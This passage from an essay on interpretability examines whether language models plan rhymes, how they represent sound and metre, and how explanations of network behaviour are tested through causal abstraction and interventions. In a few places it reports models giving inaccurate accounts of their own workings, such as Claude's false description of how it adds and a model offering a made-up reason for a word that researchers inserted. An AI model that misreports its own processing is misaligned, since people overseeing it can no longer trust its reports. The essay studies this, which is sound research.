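The attribution graphs suggest that the larger models write most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it finds the rhyme. A few graphs did contain shorter plans, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

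The two studies' results conflict, since the 23 models included Qwen3 models. A difference between the tests might explain this. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued to steer while the model chose the last word. The steering pushed strongly towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words in the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could suggest the rhyme. If this difference explains the conflict, these models lean slightly towards a rhyme as they write, but much less than Claude did in the carrot couplet.

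### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In the Claude study, the effect was at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The position matters because changing the activations on "sick" to resemble those on "pain" is much like changing the word itself, so even a model that improvised, looking back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would then rhyme with "pain". A newline has no sound, so if changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied some information to that position for later use.

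In Gemma2 9B, this copying involved two attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step. The heads read from the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but mainly affected the output towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, giving only these heads the activations they had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished whether the newline contains information about the rhyme from whether the model uses that information. They studied models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

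To find out what the newline contains, researchers trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the last word of a couplet from a model's activations. They trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better with activations from the newline than with those from the next token. This gap grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

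To find out what a model uses, they ran it on pairs of prompts such as these:

- "She felt a sudden sense of fright,"
- "She felt a sudden sense of fear,"

They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked which word the model rhymed with. Copying from the word "fear" itself made most models switch rhymes, and one continued with "someone would appear". Copying from the newline made Gemma-3-27B switch in up to 63% of completions, but the rates for all the other models were close to zero. These included Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, even though the probe had also found the rhyme at their newlines. Those models probably collect information there as a by-product of attention and then get the rhyme from the word itself.

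In Gemma-3-27B, only changing the last word works until around layer 30 of 62, after which only changing the newline works. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline, and copying only what they carry made the model switch rhymes in 57% of completions. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so these percentages are imprecise (the 63% could plausibly be from 48% to 78%), but the contrast with the other models is large.

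### Small models and the last token

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported an apparent replication of the Claude result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin gave Gemma a four-line poem with the final rhyme missing. At each token in turn, he suppressed the features for the poem's natural rhyme, "-out", and added one for "around". The probability of "around" stayed at about one in twenty million at nearly every position, but jumped to 46% at one.

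This position was the last token of the prompt, just before the missing word, not the line break. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin withdrew the claim of having found the same planning site and reported that the line break has no effect in these models.

Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean commitment early in the model's layers, rather than early in the line. While Gemma processes the token before the rhyme, rhyming words emerge at layer 14 of 26 and persist to the output. In Llama, which has 16 layers, they appear between layers 11 and 14 and then fade. Jacopin hypothesizes that a network needs more than about 16 layers to maintain such a choice, but this is based on two models that also differ in their training data and design. Some of the supporting tests are also very small. In one, skipping Gemma's layers 22 to 25 reduced the number of couplets that rhymed from two in ten to none.

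Jacopin (2026) followed this up with a much larger test in *Planning or Improvisation?*, which paired four open models, from 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, with six publicly available transcoders. He again suppressed one rhyme and added another at each position. Of 444 combinations of prompt and added rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, always strongest at the last token. But only two of the seven pairings of model and transcoder produced probabilities high enough to change what the model would write.

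To test what the position of the effect means, he also added randomly chosen features. Most of these also had their strongest effect at the last token, though it was far smaller. So an effect there shows where it is easiest to change the output, not necessarily where the model makes its choice.

In those experiments the model had only one word left to write, so it had no line to plan. Jacopin also stopped the prompt at the newline, added the feature there and let the model write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end did not change.

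All these tests used features that Jacopin had selected because they directly promote a rhyming word. A plan might be stored in some other form, so his last test didn't use features. He took two poems that were nearly identical except for the rhyme at the end of the third line, and copied all the activations at the newline, in every layer, from one to the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he copied nothing, and the experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition on the Claude finding, not a refutation. In these models, the rhyme seems to depend on what happens just before the word appears.

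### How models represent sound

A model needs information about pronunciation to rhyme, whether or not it plans, and several of the studies found features for it. Claude has features for "eet", "it" and "et" that group similar-sounding endings. Some of the features that led Gemma-2-2B to "habit" were active on pieces of phonetic notation, such as "/t/" and "/et/".

Hanna and Ameisen describe these features in the most detail. The Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" by combining a feature for the vowel with another for the final "d", rather than using a single feature for the whole rhyme. Each feature is most active on short pieces of words that share its sound, often with different spellings, so it seems to represent pronunciation and not just a string of letters. Having separate features would also help to explain the models' near misses, such as rhyming "craze" with "page",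 where the vowels match but the final consonants don't.

Jacopin compared features with a pronouncing dictionary. In a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 426,000 features, he found 287 that most strongly promoted a clean English word, and they fell into 35 rhyme groups. A transcoder with about 2.5 million features for the same model had separate features for individual rhyming words. Whether the model appears to represent rhymes or words therefore depends partly on how finely the transcoder divides its activations. Williams and colleagues raised the same difficulty about sparse autoencoders.

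### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Within a family, larger models rhyme better and show more signs of planning, and the models in which Jacopin found nothing at the newline are all small. But Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline, while Gemma2 9B, with about an eighth as many parameters, does. Gemma-2-2B planned in some programs but not in the carrot couplet. So something else must also matter, perhaps the training data or the architecture.

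Training may also do little to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of plan needs its own way of preparing for the goal, so a network may learn it only after it has exhausted easier ways to reduce its loss. They also point to the problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan found with the star-shaped map. For a couplet, this problem would mean that training always supplies a line that leads to the rhyme, even if the model would have written a different one. Reinforcement learning may reward planning more, because the model has to continue from its own words. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models with further training on instructions, but nobody has tested whether further training is why Claude plans.

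The tools may also miss plans that are spread over many features. This is a serious objection to the test on Gemma-2-2B and to Jacopin's searches for rhyme features. It is a much weaker objection to copying all the activations at the newline, which would transfer a plan in whatever form the model stored it there. But that method changes only one position. If a model stores the rhyme at both the newline and the last word, it can still get the original rhyme from the last word after the newline's activations are replaced. The null results therefore show that these models don't depend on the newline, but they don't rule out a plan stored in several places.

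The positive results can be doubted for a different reason. A feature can control the output when researchers force it to a high value, even if the model rarely uses it that way. Adding "green" to a poem about moonlight shows that Claude can write towards an inserted word, but not that it normally chooses the last word of a line this way. The same doubt applies to steering vectors, and Ma and Rui acknowledge that it may apply to the newline in Gemma-3-27B.

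This doubt is weaker for the carrot couplet. The "rabbit" features were active at the line break before anyone intervened, and suppressing them changed both the last word and the words before it. Together, these results are good evidence that Claude planned that line. But they come from one couplet in one model, and the researchers found no planned word for about half of the poems.

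## What a full explanation of a poem would have to cover

Even a complete account of how Claude arrived at "rabbit" would leave most of the couplet unexplained, because the rhyme is only one word of a line. The bee poem that Gyges asked for would need a longer explanation, because it has to keep to its metre and subject and stay grammatical for several lines. The question "why did it write that?" can also mean several things, and how much an explanation has to cover depends on which one is meant.

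### Why this word, why this poem, why poems at all

A request for an explanation often contains a hidden comparison. "Why clover?" can mean "why clover and not lavender?" or "why clover and not gravel?", and these have different answers. In a language model the comparison has an exact form. The program turns each token's score $z$ into a probability by taking $e^z$ and dividing by the total for all tokens, so for any two tokens

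$$\ln\frac{p(\text{clover})}{p(\text{lavender})} = z_{\text{clover}} - z_{\text{lavender}}$$

A feature that adds the same amount to two words' scores doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that features for bees add 4 to the scores of both "clover" and "lavender", while features for trochaic metre add 1 to "clover" and subtract 1 from "lavender". If nothing else separates them, "clover" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "lavender", entirely because of the metre. But "gravel" fits the metre as well as "clover" does, so the bee features explain the difference between those two words.

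Even when the scores are fixed, the word that appears depends on chance. If "clover" has a probability of 1/2 and "nectar" and "lavender" have 1/4 each, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "clover" if the number is below 0.5, "nectar" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and "lavender" otherwise. If the program wrote "nectar" last time and "clover" this time, the only reason may be that it drew 0.62 last time and 0.31 this time.

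An explanation of why the model wrote this poem and not another could show why the poem was of a certain kind and where it might have gone differently. It could not show that this exact poem was to be expected, because the probability of a whole poem is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A poem of 70 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a probability of about one in $10^{21}$. Once "clover" is in the text, every later word depends on it, and a single random number may determine whether the rest of the poem is set in a meadow or a herb garden.

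Repeating the same request a hundred times helps show whether a detail in a poem is largely due to chance, without looking inside the model. If 95 of the poems mention clover, the request and the parameters mostly explain why clover appears. If only five do, chance played a large part.

Explaining why the model can write poems at all means comparing Claude with an untrained network, or with GPT-2 and its muddled story about Mrs. Taylor, and describing what training put into the parameters. Someone could know exactly how Claude keeps any line trochaic without knowing why this line mentions clover, or work out why one line mentions clover without knowing how the model would handle a limerick.

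### The work that goes into the bee poem

The model first has to recognise what the user is asking for. To explain this, researchers would need to find activations that represent "trochaic" and "hexameter", and show that changing "trochaic" to "iambic" in those activations changes the verse from its first syllable. Most of what people know so far comes from watching models fail. In a conversation published by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, a user asked ChatGPT for 20 lines of blank verse, which is unrhymed and has five feet to a line. ChatGPT wrote 20 lines, but they rhymed and had seven feet. When the user asked again for blank verse, the lines had five feet, but ChatGPT rhymed "light" with "night". A model can evidently get the number of lines, the number of feet and the rhyme right or wrong separately.

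A model may also follow a request because the form is familiar. Glaser (2025), in *TrochAIc*, argues that models can write haiku in lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables because they have seen so many, but can't reliably write lines of 6, 8 and 6 because they don't really count. The bee poem raises the same question. Glaser notes that Claude is good at the metre of Longfellow's *The Song of Hiawatha*, which has four trochees to a line, while trochaic hexameter has six. If a model can reliably add the two extra feet, it probably represents something more general than the sound of Longfellow.

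Next, the model has to choose images. An explanation would name the features that made "clover" more likely, and show that suppressing them makes the model write about something else. The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that this is possible for a single subject, but it doesn't explain how a model chooses among the many things it associates with bees, or why one of them seems fresh and another stale.

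The sentences also have to be grammatical, even when the metre favours an unusual word order. Researchers have explained only small parts of how models do all this, such as how they choose between "a" and "an" before a planned word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that models predict that word's sound internally, and that changing the prediction changes the article, but it doesn't identify the computations that produce this effect. A poem requires hundreds of such choices, many of them harder.

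Coherence is difficult to define, but an experiment in Bill Benzon's *What would it mean to understand how a large language model works?* (2023) illustrates what there is to explain. He gave ChatGPT a fairy tale in which Princess Aurora calms a dragon by singing, and asked for the same story with "prince Henry the Eloquent" in her place. In the new version, the hero had short dark hair instead of long golden hair and calmed the dragon by speaking to it. The paragraph that introduces the dragon did not change at all. So the model changed what depended on the hero and left the rest alone. To explain this mechanistically, researchers would have to find where the model represents the hero's talent, and show that altering that representation changes the scene with the dragon several paragraphs later. The equivalent test for the bee poem would be to replace the bees with ants and check whether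 the clover stays in the poem.

People completely understand only the last step, picking a token from the list of probabilities, because they wrote the code for it.

### How well the lines scan

The remaining part to explain is the metre, which is easier to measure than imagery or coherence because a program can mark the stresses in a line and compare them with a pattern.

Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, took 203 human poems in fixed forms such as ballads and sonnets, and asked 30 models for poems with the same form, metre, rhyme scheme and theme. They then used a program to check the poems from seven of the models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.50 out of 1 for keeping to the form, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.47. The score combines metre and rhyme, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were metrical. The human poems don't provide a fair comparison, because the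 researchers started with 1,309 and kept only those in which the program found a regular pattern.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own poems 4.26 out of 5 for form. The program's score is probably more reliable, because *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) reports that models acting as judges missed metrical faults that human experts found.

Glaser found nearly the opposite problem, that models keep the metre too strictly. He used a program to scan over 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century iambic pentameter, in which every second syllable is nominally stressed. Real lines often leave some of those stresses out. "Is never with impunity defied" has only three, on "nev", "pun" and "fied". Three unstressed syllables came in a row in 41% of the eighteenth-century lines, but in only 5% of GPT-4o's blank verse. Asking for variation didn't help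 much. About 30% of the eighteenth-century blank verse had the pattern stressed, unstressed, unstressed, stressed, and GPT-4o used this pattern less often when the prompt asked for it.

These results are compatible, since a model can write very regular lines in the wrong form. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) and *Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) also found that models tend towards regular rhymed verse when nobody asks for it. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Neither Glaser nor Li and her co-authors measured trochaic hexameter.

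English is also the easiest case, because models are trained on so much of it. In Modern Greek, a rhyme depends on which syllable carries the stress. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that models wrote valid rhymed poems in at most 4% of attempts unaided, and in up to 73.1% when a program checked the sounds.

### What models represent about stress

Writing in metre doesn't require the ability to describe it. Glaser showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scanned Shakespeare sonnet and asked it to scan another, Sonnet 129. Its stress marks matched the reference in only 2 of the 14 lines. A much smaller model that Glaser had trained to scan matched 8, but it had the advantage of having learned from the output of the same program that produced the reference (with human corrections). Claude did worst with lines that open on a stressed syllable. It marked "Mad in pursuit and in possession so" as trochaic throughout,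 when only the opening is reversed.

Glaser's conclusion that even models like Sonnet 4.5 lack prosodic information seems too strong. It is hard to see how GPT-4o could write such regular lines without any information about stress. One of Glaser's own experiments also suggests otherwise. He trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost*, with no stress marks. The model then wrote lines that, like Milton's, had ten syllables, varied the position of the pause and ran on past the line end. Without this training, the same model was instructed to write as Milton, but it kept pausing after the fourth syllable and stopped at the end of every line.

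Probes give more direct evidence. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) used them to look for the number of syllables in a word. About a fifth of the way through GPT-2's layers, a probe predicted the number very well for words whose tokens match their syllables ($R^2 = 0.98$), and less well for other words (0.74). Token boundaries that don't match a word's syllables therefore seem to make the syllables harder for the model to represent. Pronunciation was much harder to recover, and the score was at most 0.24 at the depths tested.

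Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied which words people emphasise when they read a sentence aloud. This isn't the same as metre, which depends mostly on the stress within words, but a line of verse needs both. They used audiobook recordings in which a program had sorted every word into one of three levels of emphasis, and tested how well the text alone could predict the level:

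| Method | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Give each word its most common level | 62.0% |
| Probe on Qwen3.8 27B, each word without context | 62.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3.8 27B, words in context | 66.7% |
| Ask Qwen3.8 27B, no examples | 58.6% |
| Ask Qwen3.8 27B, 500 examples | 62.0% |

The model's activations contain information about emphasis beyond the identity of each word, but its answers were no better than a list of words with their usual levels of emphasis. The gap is only a few points, and it couldn't be much larger, because the text leaves much of the emphasis up to the reader. When two people read the same text aloud, the program gave their words the same level just 63.8% of the time.

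Models do better when the context makes clear which word to stress. On a test of this kind in *Knowing What to Stress* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the intended word from text alone 88.1% of the time.

None of these studies connects a representation of stress to the choice of a word in a poem. For the bee poem, an explanation would have to show how the model keeps track of its place in the line. A line of trochaic hexameter has 12 syllables, so an ideal predictor has to represent which of the 12 positions comes next and which words have a stress pattern that fits there. Researchers studying Claude have found how it counts characters towards a line break, and it would make sense to look for a similar mechanism that counts syllables. The explanation would be convincing if shifting the model's count by one syllable made it choose words that fit the wrong position but left the grammar and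 subject intact.

### Tracing a line to its training text

Another way to explain a line is to ask where it came from. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a tool for this, OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long stretches of text that match a passage the model wrote. Outsiders can do this only if the training data is published, so nobody outside Anthropic could do it for the bee poem.

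A match shows only that the model could have copied a phrase, not that it did. "In the early morning" probably has thousands of matches, and it would be odd to say that any one of them caused the phrase. A new line has no long match. Benzon's experiments also suggest that a model's memory doesn't work like a search. He gave ChatGPT the words "long endure. We are", which span two sentences of the Gettysburg Address. It named the speech correctly, but the passage it quoted as the context didn't contain those words.

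Influence functions measure something closer to a cause. They estimate how the probability of an output would change if one training text had counted slightly more during training. If $f$ is the log-probability of the output, and $L(z, \theta)$ is the loss on training text $z$, the influence of $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the final parameters. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the direction in which extra weight on the text would move the parameters, and $\nabla f(\theta)$ turns that movement into a change in the output. Suppose the model has one parameter, the curvature is 4, the slope of the loss on a text about meadows is −2, and the slope of the log-probability of "clover" is 3. The influence is then $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 1.5$. Because this is positive,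 more weight on that text would have made "clover" more likely.

For a real model, $H$ is far too large to compute, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential texts often shared a theme with the output rather than its wording, and the influence was spread over many texts.

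A complete list of the training texts that influenced "clover" would show which ones made the word more likely. It would partly explain why the model associates bees with clover, but not how the model uses that association. The Clock and Pizza networks learned different methods from the same sums, so a list of those sums couldn't show which method a network uses. Metre is even harder to trace, because it probably comes from a very large number of poems that each contributed a little.

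### Whether the model's own account is evidence

It would save a lot of work if people could rely on the reasons Claude gave for mentioning clover. Gyges calls language models "unreliable narrators", and the false report on addition supports this, but that case shows only that a report can be wrong.

A model can in principle report accurately why it wrote a word, because its attention steps can draw on the activations from just before then. But anyone who reads the poem can guess that "clover" is there because bees like it and because it is a trochee. Claude's reasons are evidence about its own workings only if they contain something an outside reader couldn't have guessed, and even then someone would have to check them. Claude can't report the random draw at all, because the draw was never among the activations.

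*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check a model's reports about its internal state. Researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept to a model and then ask it about its internal state. Because they chose the concept, they know the right answer. They conclude that current models have a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness". The best model detected and named the added concept only about a fifth of the time.

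One of these experiments is directly relevant to the clover. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word a mistake. But if the researchers had also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it gave a reason for writing it. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on how well the word fitted the text, but the reason it gave was still false because the researchers had inserted the word.

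Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a tool called the Jacobian lens to identify a set of representations, the J-space, that a model can put into words. The idea comes from a theory of the brain in which only a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the scientists who developed that theory, contributed to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), most of a model's processing doesn't involve the J-space, including what produces fluent and grammatical text.

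If that is right, how far we should trust the reasons Claude gives depends on what they are about. Claude might be able to report that it had a meadow in mind, but not how it kept the stresses in place. The emphasis study is consistent with this, since the probe found more information in the model than its answers revealed, but nobody has tested the idea on the metre of a poem.

Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Before writing one poem, DeepSeek-R1 planned the stanzas, listed rhymes and criticised its own word choices. Li and her co-authors print this reasoning and take it as proof that the model's process "is not a black box". The reasoning is better evidence than reasons given afterwards, because it is part of the model's input when it writes the poem. But the same unexplained computation produced the reasoning, one token at a time, so a list of rhymes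 doesn't show how the model found words that rhyme.

### Poe on "The Raven"

People's accounts of their own poems have a similar problem. In 1846, a year after "The Raven" made him famous, Edgar Allan Poe published the essay "The Philosophy of Composition". He claimed that nothing in the poem came from accident or intuition, and that he had worked it out step by step like a mathematical problem. He said he first settled on a length of about a hundred lines, so that people could read it in one sitting. He wanted a sad tone and a one-word refrain, and decided that the refrain should have a long "o" and an "r", which led him to "Nevermore". Then he needed a speaker that would repeat the word without thinking, and he considered a parrot before choosing a raven.

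Many readers have doubted this. T. S. Eliot remarked a century later that if Poe had really planned the poem so carefully, he might have taken more trouble over it. The essay also leaves out likely sources. Poe had reviewed Dickens's *Barnaby Rudge*, which has a talking raven, and had written that the bird could have played a more prophetic part. His essay mentions the novel but not the raven. It also omits Elizabeth Barrett's "Lady Geraldine's Courtship", a poem in a similar metre that rhymes "uncertain" with "purple curtain", as "The Raven" does.

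A reader who traces Poe's sources learns things about the poem that his own essay on it omits. The essay may still be partly true, much as Gyges thinks Claude's reasons for the clover are. No one can remove *Barnaby Rudge* from Poe's reading to see whether he would have kept the parrot, but researchers can at least suppress a feature in a language model and have the model write the line again.

### Benzon's objection

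All of this assumes that people would recognise an explanation if they found one, which Benzon doubts. Someone who opens the bonnet of a car can work out what the parts do because they know that the engine is supposed to turn the wheels. A language model is supposed to produce language, but nobody has a complete account of how language works. Linguists disagree about syntax, and they know even less about how sentences combine into larger texts. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* takes 1,860 pages to describe English sentences, and it doesn't explain the mechanisms behind them. Benzon asks whether anyone expects interpretability researchers to produce something like that and then do the same for stories, histories and repair manuals. He sees almost no chance of finding the mechanisms of language by rummaging in models.

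In the best explanation of a trained network, Nanda and colleagues could see that the network was adding angles because they already knew the trigonometric identities. Someone who didn't know trigonometry could have studied the same parameters and found no method in them. Poetics has nothing as exact as those identities for describing metre, and much less for describing what makes an image apt.

But a theory can be useful long before it is complete. Researchers identified rhyme features with little more than a pronouncing dictionary. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 1B arranges vowels in a pattern that differs from the way the human mouth forms them. The researchers could notice the difference because phoneticians had already described human vowels well. The result also counts against Benzon's working assumption that whatever a model does with language resembles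 what people do.

Studying models might also improve the theories, and Glaser hopes it will give scholars a better sense of what human poetry is. He compared human verse with GPT-4o's and found that human poets write lighter lines, often with four stresses instead of five. He attributes this to the small unstressed words, like "to" and "in", that English syntax needs. A theory that only lists the permitted patterns of stress would allow GPT-4o's lines but not account for this difference. The model's verse made it clearer why it matters to count stresses, as the metrist Marina Tarlinskaja had already done by hand. She found that Shakespeare stressed the second, fourth, sixth and eighth syllables 71% of the time on average, and Pope 84%.

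Researchers can also do experiments on a model that they could not do on a poet. If a scholar proposes a rule of metre, researchers can look for something in the model that corresponds to it, remove it, and see which of the model's lines no longer scan. The result would apply only to the model, so they would need separate evidence that poets follow the same rule.

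## How to test whether an explanation is right and complete

An explanation of how a model rhymes can be wrong, or it can be right about one part of the network and leave out the rest. Researchers have five main ways to check, listed here roughly from loosest to strictest: predicting the network's outputs on new inputs, predicting the effects of interventions, replacing part of the network with the explanation, rebuilding the behaviour in ordinary code, and proving a bound on the network's performance.

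### Predicting outputs

An explanation can predict a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. For example, carrying the 1 predicts Claude's sums, but Claude doesn't add that way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 get every answer right, but the number of units that carry the answer varies between networks. A group of units carries the answer if copying its activations from a run on another input nearly always changes the output accordingly. The smallest group the researchers found had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

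### Predicting what an intervention will do

Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether changes to a network have the same effects as matching changes to a proposed algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm for two-digit addition is to add the ones digits, note whether to carry a 1, and then add the tens digits and the carry. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If the algorithm is run on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, the answer becomes 81.

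A network that uses this algorithm must hold the carry somewhere in its activations. Copying that part of the activations from a run on 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64 should therefore make the network answer 81. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They repeat it on $N$ pairs of inputs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$, and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathrm{network}(b_i;\, V \leftarrow V(s_i)) = \mathrm{algorithm}(b_i;\, v \leftarrow v(s_i))\,\big]$$

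Here $v$ is a variable in the algorithm, such as the carry, and $V$ is the part of the network that supposedly holds it. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

A variable rarely has neurons of its own, so researchers apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and then convert the result back to activations. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the map that gives the highest accuracy. The map is usually a rotation, which turns the axes without stretching or bending anything.

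*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether the objects match in both pairs. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. No set of neurons corresponded to those steps, but the researchers found the steps after rotating the network's activation space.

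The accuracy is only an estimate, and some claims take many tests to check. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the number of tests needed to check a claim about a circuit was inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many tests.

### Many explanations that pass

More than one explanation can achieve a perfect score, which makes the score weaker evidence that any one of them is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

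The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched for explanations from both ends:

- They removed parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.
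- They took two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to search for the intermediate steps of each. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one.

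These numbers are so large partly because the task is so small. XOR has only four possible inputs (the researchers added some noise to them), so little evidence could rule an explanation out. A language model has far more inputs and must do many things with the same parameters. Méloux and his co-authors found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. But a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. The two incompatible published explanations of one model that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention suggest that the problem of multiple explanations also affects ordinary research.

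Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions, without having to choose between them. But someone who wants to know whether Claude planned a rhyme does have to choose, because planning and improvising are rival answers to that question, and if both explanations passed every test, the question would remain unanswered.

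### A mapping that does the work itself

The alignment map causes a different problem because the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that every layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output. They argue that real language models come close to meeting both.

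If the activations identify the input exactly, a very complicated map could recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and then produce activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The network would then only pass the input to the map and output the result.

In practice the map doesn't need to be that complicated. Sutter and his co-authors tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right name is Juana. Their algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose the answer. When the map was itself an eight-layer network, the interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. Because untrained models can also reach this score, it is not evidence about what training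 produced.

### Limits on the mapping

The main reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. One argument for such limits is that later layers can easily use information that lies along a straight direction. But a network may not store everything this way, and a researcher who allows only rotations will miss whatever it stores differently.

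*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the problem to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, if the rules for matching physical states to computational states are loose enough, ordinary objects implement computations that nobody would credit them with. The paper accepts the weak definition, on which a network implements any algorithm that someone can map onto it, because even a strange map lets people control the network's output. But it argues that not every such map is a good explanation. People want to use an explanation to predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair separately, the same method should work on arrows. There is no reason to expect an artificial map to keep working on new cases.

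The experiments support this. When Sutter and his co-authors tested their map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. Other researchers have found that variables located with linear maps help predict which unfamiliar versions of a task a model will get right, for instance when a question about prices switches from dollars to Turkish lira. Predicting outputs is a weak test on its own but a good check on a mapping.

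Even simple maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that a language model certainly doesn't follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. With a rotation plus a linear stretch of just two coordinates, they found a "feature" that seemed to follow the rule. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the model, one that separates "man" from "woman" and one that makes a plural verb more likely, so a swap along the first also moved the activations along the second.

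The same thing happened with a rule that a researcher might really propose. Rotations alone failed to locate a carry in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly looser map succeeded by combining a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that simply raises or lowers the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them to add. The drop might understate their role, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Still, a researcher should show both that swapping a feature changes the output as predicted and that removing it makes the model perform worse.

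*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits the size of its linear maps so they cannot amplify a faint signal. That should make parasite features harder to find, but it won't rule them out, because the 2026 proof also covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

### Replacing part of the network

An explanation can pass every intervention test and still describe only a small part of what a network does. Researchers can find out how much is missing by replacing part of the network with the computation the explanation describes for it, then measuring the loss. The account of modular addition passed this test unusually well, because the loss fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with five cosines.

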